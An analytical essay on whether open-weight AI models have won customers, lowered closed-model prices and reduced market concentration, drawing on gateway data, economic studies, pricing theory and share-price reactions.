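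Much of the new open-model traffic also replaced cheap closed-model tokens, which had brought in little money. Between April and July, Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. Vercel attributes the change mostly to consumer products such as personal assistants. Anthropic's share of tokens fell by only two percentage points between June and July, and the company took 65% of the spending in July.

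Spending on closed models through the gateway rose about 30% from June to July, even though their share fell, because total spending grew 37%.

Open models can also help customers a lot while taking a low share of spending. If a host of open models halves its price and its customers use the same number of tokens, the customers save money, but open models' share of spending falls.

### How far to trust gateway data

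Most of this evidence comes from two gateways, and estimates of their market share differ widely. Using Menlo Ventures' survey, Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter accounted for 1.06% of API spending in the first half of 2025. In May and June, OpenRouter handled 0.43% of the tokens that Google processed and brought in 0.30% of OpenAI's estimated API revenue.

Token counts from a few months later suggest that OpenRouter's share was 5% to 10%. According to a16z's *State of AI*, which announced the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's entire API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. OpenRouter's share was about 10% if OpenAI's API handled nearly all other tokens, and 5% if the whole market handled 20 trillion a day. The investment firm a16z has a stake in OpenRouter, so it has some interest in making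 the platform look representative.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to. A gateway can handle a larger share of tokens than of spending if its customers choose cheap models. Google's count also includes tokens from its own products, such as search, which would not go through a gateway. By August 2026, OpenRouter's daily volume was about ten times what a16z had reported, so none of the 2025 estimates is a reliable guide to its current share. Vercel's gateway is much smaller and handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, which OpenRouter could handle in a few days.

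Gateway data leaves out most AI use by large companies, including direct contracts with model developers and clouds, chatbot subscriptions and self-hosted models. Activant Capital reports that Amazon's cloud served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous quarters combined. Gateway data also leaves out much open-model use. Fireworks alone reports about four times as many tokens a day as OpenRouter, nearly all of them from models its customers have specialised.

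Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's data probably overstates the popularity of open models, because the service attracts customers who like to experiment and makes switching easy. Companies with strict security rules are more likely to buy a closed model directly from its developer. But some of those companies run open models on their own machines, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use.

Vercel's method undercounts open models. Its June and July figures included only models that four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) served themselves. This leaves out gpt-oss and Gemma, as well as Kimi K3 when Fireworks or Together runs it. If Vercel used the same method in August, none of the 14% of spending went to independent hosts. Vercel also values tokens at list prices, so its figures don't reflect discounts.

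Databricks, a data-management company, publishes an index of figures from a gateway that thousands of businesses use. The index counts a wider range of open models, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. But it charts spending on closed and open models separately, so it doesn't show how spending is divided between them.

The gateways are better evidence of how customers choose when switching is easy than of how the whole market spends. If customers still pay for closed models there, where changing supplier takes a minute, they must have some reason other than the difficulty of switching.

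### The capability gap

The simplest explanation is that closed models are better. In a comparison Mozilla made in early September 2026, closed models had the four highest scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and open models had the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

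Mozilla also used data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Mozilla calculated that open models were about 4.4 months behind, and that closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It concluded that either kind of model can do jobs of under eight hours. That seems generous, since a business can rarely rely on a model that fails half the time, and the better model may be worth paying for on shorter jobs too.

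In August, Activant Capital estimated a longer lag of about six months, but it compared GLM-5.2 with an older GPT model and did not use Kimi K3. All these comparisons quickly become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mozilla's comparison came out, and Moonshot started selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

There is good evidence that some customers will pay for a small lead. Astra costs twice as much per token as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models two days after it reached Vercel's gateway. Its share then stayed between 28% and 39% until at least mid-September, so customers kept using it after first trying it.

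A lag of four months matters most to customers who always want the latest model, and many customers do. In November, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported Vercel data showing that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. A customer who insists on the best model available will nearly always choose a closed one, even if an open model will match it a few months later.

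The capability gap does not explain why customers in 2025 paid more for closed models that scored lower than open ones. Either the tests failed to measure something important or those customers had other reasons for choosing closed models.

### The cost of a mistake

A closed model can cost less per finished job if failures are expensive, as in the earlier programming example. At the August price ratio on Vercel's gateway, a job that costs 10 cents with an open model costs 78 cents with a closed one. If each failure costs $20 in staff time, the closed model breaks even when it fails 3.4 fewer times per 100 jobs. If each failure costs 50 cents, the closed model is more expensive even if it never fails, because the extra 68 cents per job exceeds the cost of a failure.

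Spending on Vercel's gateway fits this explanation. In June, Anthropic received 61% of all spending. Its share was at least 72% in each of the areas where Vercel considers mistakes most costly: coding agents, back-office agents and software that generates apps. Back-office agents used 5% of the tokens but accounted for 14% of the spending, so their tokens cost nearly three times the average.

People also tend to use open and closed models for different work on OpenRouter. In 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use there, while role-playing, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Mistakes matter less in role-playing than in programming, where a bug in a payments system, for example, can be very expensive.

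The division also exists within industries. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. A company might use DeepSeek to search its files and summarise the results, and pay for Claude to make the difficult changes. Similarly, Harvey still sends its hardest legal work to Claude.

But Vercel's figures show what customers pay for, not how often each model succeeds, and customers could be wrong about what they need. Companies that measure their own costs sometimes find they were paying too much. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34% and per session by 52%, partly by using open-weight models from inference providers. Since the cost per session fell further, Uber's engineers must also have made about 27% fewer requests per session. So cheaper models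 were not the only source of the savings, and evidently they did not make people keep repeating failed requests.

Cost per finished task is therefore a well-supported reason to buy closed models for difficult work, but it is a poor reason to use one model for everything, as Uber seems to have found.

### Switching costs and habit

Nagle and Yue list switching costs and inattention among the possible explanations. They illustrate some customers' caution with the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM.

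Aubakirova and colleagues found some evidence that customers stick with a model that suits them. About 40% of the users who first tried Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. They argue that the early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and then built their systems around it. But people who stay may simply be satisfied. Some DeepSeek users left and came back a month or two later, apparently after trying the alternatives, which suggests that switching models is not very difficult.

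Customers on Vercel's gateway pay attention to which models they use and change them often, which takes an edit to one line of code. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* from May 2026 found that busy applications used more than 30 models on average. In July, 81% of all tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

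Many customers moved to cheaper models, but not always to open ones. Nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, according to Kitson, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. An application written for Fable probably needs fewer changes to work with Opus than with Kimi. The work of switching may therefore keep customers with one developer even when they change models, though they may also just think Opus is better.

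Switching models also takes more than editing one line. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote in August that adoption by large companies was still at an early stage, and that the tools programmers use to work with models had yet to adapt to models from different developers, as Vaughan-Nichols reports. Developers of coding agents, for example, often design them around one company's models.

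Switching costs probably explain only part of the spending on closed models through gateways, since gateway customers switch so often. These costs could be much higher for companies that don't use gateways, which may have one contract and software built for one model, but nobody seems to have measured them across many firms.

### Contracts and liability

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can offer a large company a contract, a support team and legal recourse if things go wrong. Nagle and Yue suggest that a small inference provider may not be able to offer the same protection.

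Gateway customers pay by the token and can leave at any time, so contracts cannot explain why closed models take so much of the spending there. Contracts could still be why large companies have been slower to adopt open models. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model from any developer or host in production, although open models already handled 29% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway.

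That difference could also have other causes. Large companies may have harder tasks, stricter security rules or more software to rewrite. They can now buy an open model, Kimi K3, through Microsoft under a familiar contract. If contracts and liability were the main obstacle, open-model sales should grow much faster through the large clouds than through independent hosts. Neither the clouds nor the hosts publish figures detailed enough to test this.

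### Distrust of Chinese developers

Most of the open models that outperformed closed ones in the 2025 simulation came from China. Nagle and Yue could not tell how many customers avoided them for that reason, but they talked to organisations that thought a Chinese model would send their data to China even if it ran on the organisation's own machines. Eastwood reports another common misconception, that using an open model makes private data public. In both cases, the company is confusing the model's developer with whoever runs it.

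Some concerns are more reasonable, including possible US restrictions and objections from a company's own customers. But distrust has not stopped gateway customers from using Chinese models heavily. The four developers that Vercel counts as open-weight are all Chinese, and their share of tokens grew more than fivefold between December 2025 and August 2026, while officials in Washington were discussing restrictions. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, about the same as open models from everywhere else. In some weeks, the Chinese models reached nearly 30% of all use.

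More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, so its customers may worry less about Chinese models than an American hospital does. The evidence that distrust of these models affects spending comes mainly from individual companies, such as Tanium, which was unsure whether to offer them. Those companies may be unusual or may include many of the largest buyers.

The American open-weight models Ergo and Beam should help to show whether large companies pay for closed models because they distrust Chinese developers. Ergo came close to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's programming test, so if companies that refused Kimi now move work from Claude or GPT to Ergo, that distrust was costing them money. Companies that keep paying for closed models must have had other reasons.

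## Whether open releases have lowered prices and spread market power

Customers who keep paying for closed models can still gain from open ones if the competition makes closed models cheaper. There is strong evidence that open models are cheap, but that doesn't show they have lowered the price of closed models or weakened a few developers' power over the market. Those two claims each need their own evidence. There is much less of it, and most of it consists of events that happened at about the same time.

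### The price gap at equal quality

Demirer and colleagues gathered OpenRouter's prices and token counts, partly from Internet Archive copies of its pages, and matched them to the models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only about half of the models had scores, but those handled 87% of the tokens. The four economists also used Microsoft's records of what Azure customers bought between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of them work for Microsoft, and a third works for both Amazon and Boston University.

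In a regression on 152 models, Demirer and colleagues estimated that an open model costs 87% less per input token than a closed one with the same score. This estimate adjusts for differences between developers, so in effect it compares open and closed models from the same company, and few companies sell both. Simpler regressions gave 89% and 91%. A later version of the paper, published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 without the fourth author or the Azure data, kept the estimate of about 90%.

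The gap is an average, and it was much smaller for the best open model of July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports what it cost to run all the tests in the Intelligence Index on each model:

| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | $3,753 |
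| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 used about 130 million output tokens, twice as many as the median model, and was the slowest of the six. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so a customer looking for a low price in July did not necessarily need an open model.

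### How strongly hosts compete

Open models are supposed to stay cheap because any company can start hosting them. The number of inference providers that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in the 13 months from November 2024. Both counts include any providers that had since left, so the rise is weaker evidence of entry than it first appears.

Most open models had little competition between hosts. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models with at least ten hosts and 137 with only one. Prices for the same open model often differed widely between hosts, while hosts of the same closed model charged almost identical prices. Most hosts of Kimi K3 also charged almost identical prices in 2026.

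The four economists also estimated how customers respond when one host becomes cheaper than another. They used 32,539 daily observations of open models to compare hosts selling the same model on the same day, adjusting for each host's usual popularity. They found a price elasticity of 1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but earns only about 1% more revenue.

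That is a surprisingly weak response for a product that customers can buy elsewhere by changing a setting. In the simple theory of competition, the cheapest host would take nearly all the traffic. By the standard formula for a profit-maximising seller, a host facing an elasticity of 1.11 should charge about ten times its marginal cost:

price ÷ marginal cost = 1.11 ÷ (1.11 − 1) ≈ 10

Hosts are unlikely to have margins that high. Even Cerebras, which charges extra for speed, sold cloud services for only about twice their direct cost in early 2026. The estimate probably misses customers who take weeks to switch, and a busy host can't serve many more customers however low its price. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's automatic routing. The estimate's margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be below 1.

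The economists conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, because customers switch between hosts more readily than they increase their overall use. The response could still be much larger over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap tokens.

### What a closed developer should do

A closed developer facing cheap open rivals could cut all its prices or none. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, works out which response would earn it the most. In their theory, one developer has a better model, and open rivals sell a cheaper one at cost. The developer can't tell which customers value good answers most, so it offers a menu of packages and lets customers choose.

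Customers who care least about answer quality use only the open model. Those in the middle buy from the leading developer, which makes their package just large enough that they have no reason to buy open tokens as well. The most demanding customers also buy from the leader, and buy as much as they would if the open model did not exist. Depending on costs and customers, one or more of these groups may disappear. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, concludes that the closed developer should lower its prices for mid-range users.

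For example, an online shop might value a small package of tokens from a closed model at $100 a month, and a patent law firm might value a large package at $1,000. Without open models, the developer can charge the shop up to $100. If an open model would leave the shop $70 better off, the developer can charge the shop at most $30, because at any higher price the shop would gain more from the open model.

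The open model makes too many mistakes for the law firm, but the firm could buy the shop's package instead of the large one. If the shop's package is worth $200 to the firm, buying it for $30 leaves the firm $170 better off, so the developer can charge at most $830 for the large package. When the small package cost $100, it could charge up to $900. The open model therefore cuts the shop's price by 70% and the law firm's by about 8%, even though neither of them uses it.

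The developer could protect the higher price by making the small package less useful to law firms, perhaps by leaving out its best model. In either case, the theory predicts large price cuts for ordinary work and small or no cuts for the most demanding work.

This prediction is hard to test with public API prices. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge developers a fixed price per token instead of selling packages, which TSE interprets as a sign that they want growth more than immediate profit. A company with that aim might cut prices even without open rivals. Large customers also negotiate private contracts, where a closed developer could give mid-range users a discount that public prices wouldn't show.

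### Closed prices around open releases

Closed developers were cutting prices before open models came close to them in quality. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Llama 2, the best-known open model at the time, was much weaker. According to TSE, the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell by around 90% in its first 16 months, a period that ended about six months before DeepSeek released R1.

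R1 is a better test because it was a serious rival at a far lower price. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. The table lists what closed developers charged after R1 and two later open releases.

| Date | Closed model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Preceding open release |
|---|---|---|---|
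| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 / $4.40 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January |
| 5 February 2025 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 for input | DeepSeek R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3 / $15, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | $75 / $150 | DeepSeek R1 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3 | $2 / $8, down from $10 / $40 | Updated R1, late May |
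| July 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25, the same as Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3, 16 July |

OpenAI's prices in early 2025 look much as the theory predicts. It offered o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, for ordinary work and charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 input as for GPT-4o input. However, OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, a month before R1 was released, and Google had been offering an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash since that December. OpenAI may have lowered o3-mini's planned price after seeing R1, but outsiders can't tell.

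Other prices fit the theory less well. People used Anthropic's Sonnet models for a great deal of everyday programming, so under the theory their price should have fallen, but Anthropic kept it unchanged. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% even though o3 was one of its most capable reasoning models, and attributed the cut to a more efficient serving system.

In 2026 Anthropic answered Kimi K3 within days with a better model at an unchanged price, and by October it was selling Opus 5.5 for 20% less than Opus 5. OpenAI's main models became more expensive per token. A million output tokens cost $10 with GPT-4o in late 2024, $14 with GPT-5.2 and $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.2 cost $14, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale cost 41 cents, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was considering deep price cuts, but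 GPT-6 Astra, released in September, cost twice as much per token as Sol. The newer models can do far more, so the price of a given level of ability may still have fallen.

Posted prices show only part of any response to open models, because closed developers tend to keep a model's price fixed and offer better quality in the next version. Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed models changed in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. Customers also used falling prices to upgrade. In 2025 the average price they paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens, while the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

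*LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes passages from the journal version in which the economists give three reasons for falling prices: better model designs, cheaper hardware and serving, and competition. They attribute the competition partly to closed developers undercutting each other. The price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the cheapest model can be an open one, so such a fall could happen without any closed developer cutting its prices.

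### Half-lives and the break of May 2024

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University, says that every major open release led closed developers to cut prices, but does not test this for each release. Its main evidence is a set of price trends and a date when the trend appears to change.

Du fits a curve of constant percentage decline to the prices in each tier:

price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt)

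The half-life, the time a price takes to fall by half, is ln 2 ÷ λ. In the economy tier, λ is 0.629, so the half-life is 1.10 years.

| Tier | Number of prices | Half-life | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices fell much faster for ordinary models than for flagship models, which seems to match the theory's prediction. But the data include only 60 observations, and the fitted curve explains almost none of the variation in flagship prices, so the estimate of 3.59 years for their half-life means very little.

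The tiers are a bigger problem, because Du defines them by price. Models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens are flagships, so a flagship that drops to $4 leaves the tier, and its price cut disappears from the tier's trend. Du also doesn't apply the definition consistently. The middle tier should run from $0.50 to $5, but its fitted curve starts at about $61, and Du's typical example is GPT-4's fall from $30 to $2. Including expensive old models in the middle tier makes its prices appear to fall faster. If those models were in the flagship tier, that tier would probably show a much steeper decline.

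To find a turning point, Du uses a Chow test, which checks whether two trend lines, one before a date and one after it, fit the prices better than a single line. Du tried many dates and found the largest improvement in fit at 1 May 2024. The reported p-value of 0.005 would be strong evidence if Du had picked that date in advance. But trying many dates makes a large improvement more likely to appear by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold, and the evidence is much weaker by that standard.

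Even if the break is real, the test can't identify its cause. In May 2024 DeepSeek released the open model V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. Du's second-best date, 1 July 2024, is close to the launch of another closed model, GPT-4o mini.

Du also reports that the measured quality a dollar could buy rose about fourfold during 2024, but by less than 4% the following year. R1 came out at the start of that year, so one would expect a larger gain then if open releases were driving the improvement.

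In the paper's figures for reasoning models, cheap open models can easily look like price cuts by closed ones. Du calculates that reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models in late 2024 but half as much in early 2025. The early 2025 figure uses the price of R1, an open model, while OpenAI still charged $15 for o1. The ratio rose to 23 in the next quarter, when o3 arrived at $10. R1 gave customers a cheap alternative, but these figures don't show that it made OpenAI's reasoning models cheaper.

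### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

If an open developer enters and takes 10 points from the leader, the shares become 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the index falls to 3,000. If it takes the same 10 points from the smallest company, the index falls only to 3,600. The effect of an open release on concentration therefore depends on which company loses customers.

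Du estimates that the concentration index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the market "moderately concentrated". That label is based on an old threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. The 2023 US merger guidelines set the threshold at 1,800, so by Du's figures the market is still highly concentrated. This weakens Du's conclusion that the fall makes antitrust action less urgent.

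Most of the decline came from OpenAI, whose share fell from 65% to 34%, cutting its contribution to the index from 4,225 points to 1,156. DeepSeek's share grew from nothing to 13%. If its customers had been spread among the other companies in proportion to their size, the index would be about 2,530. By that calculation, DeepSeek accounts for less than a fifth of the decline. Other open developers may account for more, but much of OpenAI's lost share must have gone to closed rivals such as Anthropic and Google.

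Du had no sales data and estimated the market shares from proxies. Measured concentration also depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or spending. Anthropic's 65% share of spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026 is enough by itself to put the concentration index for spending there above 4,200. Taboga counts tokens on OpenRouter and finds that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of the total in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though their weekly token count grew almost fortyfold.

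Demirer and colleagues calculated the index separately for different kinds of work on OpenRouter in 2025. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. For translation it was close to 8,000, about the same as in a market where one company has 89% and another has 11%. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different fields. A translation company may therefore have fewer real alternatives than the overall index suggests, although the economists don't claim that each kind of work is a separate market.

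They also found that overall concentration stayed fairly stable during 2025. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI launched a cheap closed model for programming. If open models strongly reduced concentration, it would probably have fallen and then risen again over the year.

The index also treats a developer's share the same way whether or not the developer controls who sells its models. DeepSeek's 13% adds 169 points, just as a closed developer's 13% would, although other companies can sell DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models without its permission. If 13 hosts each sold 1% of the market's tokens using DeepSeek's models, counting the hosts instead of DeepSeek would add only 13 points. Counting the developer makes more sense for a model like Kimi K3, whose developer can refuse large hosts.

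### Whether leaders can keep their customers

A market with few large sellers can still be competitive if customers often switch between them. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

But a new model often replaces an older one from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers quickly switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of the older model fell by almost as much as use of the new one grew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any traffic.

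In Microsoft's records, slightly more than half of Azure's AI customers used only one model in a typical month in mid-2025, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as customers trying new models more than deliberately dividing work among them. However, Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, and its records don't include what the same companies bought elsewhere.

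In newer figures, companies appear to depend less on one supplier, though the second supplier is often closed too. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) finds that 52% of US businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic now use both. Adoption of Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July and overtook adoption of OpenAI. Competition from Anthropic, another closed developer, would probably have put pressure on OpenAI's prices even without open models.

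A few customers leave closed models altogether. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

### What share prices can show

If an open release weakens the closed developers, investors should expect lower profits from them. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Taboga measured how much each company's closing price changed between the first and last days of a short period.

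| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

The US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses. Taboga attributes the difference to R1 changing investors' beliefs about the cost of AI. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors expected laboratories to need fewer chips. K3 cost nearly as much to use as the leading closed models, so it mainly added another supplier.

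Chinese developers in a similar position to Moonshot lost the most in July. Zhipu had published the highest-scoring open model before K3. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have large businesses in other fields, and their shares barely moved.

This suggests that an open release can hurt other open developers more than closed ones. It may reduce competition later if the developers it hurts can no longer afford to train and publish good models.

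The study can't establish that the releases caused these changes, and Taboga doesn't claim that they did. It reports the raw changes, whereas a standard event study would subtract the return each share would normally earn given the market's movement that day. Companies were also publishing earnings in both periods, and in July investors were reassessing chip makers generally while the conflict between the United States and Iran worsened.

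The evidence on the two leading closed developers is especially thin. Neither had listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga used futures contracts from cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price. Anthropic's contract fell by about as much as the S&P 500.

Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia lost 17% of its value after R1's release because they feared weaker demand for chips, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

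Even an accurate share price reflects expected profits, not what customers pay. A closed developer's shares could fall because it has to cut prices, which helps its customers, or because it loses customers while keeping its prices the same. The hosts and startups that gain most from open models are often private companies, and their customers' savings may not appear in any share price. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) found that stock returns included a premium linked to some kinds of AI use, such as long prompts, but not to the use of open-weight models.

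### Causes and coincidences

Demirer and colleagues' comparison of hosts comes closest to causal evidence. It compares the same model across hosts on the same day, so differences in model quality can't explain why the cheaper host gets more traffic. It supports the claim that hosts of open models compete on price, but it includes no closed models.

No comparable evidence shows that open releases lower the prices of closed models. Some price cuts came soon after an open release, but others came before open models were serious rivals, and costs and competition between closed developers were changing throughout. Cheap open models probably affect closed prices for routine work, but these studies don't show by how much. The fall in concentration is also weak evidence that open models spread market power, since OpenAI lost customers to closed developers too.

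A more convincing study would use an open release that closed developers did not expect. It would compare the prices customers paid for closed products that gained a close open substitute with the prices they paid for similar products that did not. If prices in the two groups had followed the same trend before the release, and those in the first group then fell relative to the second, the open model would be the most likely cause.
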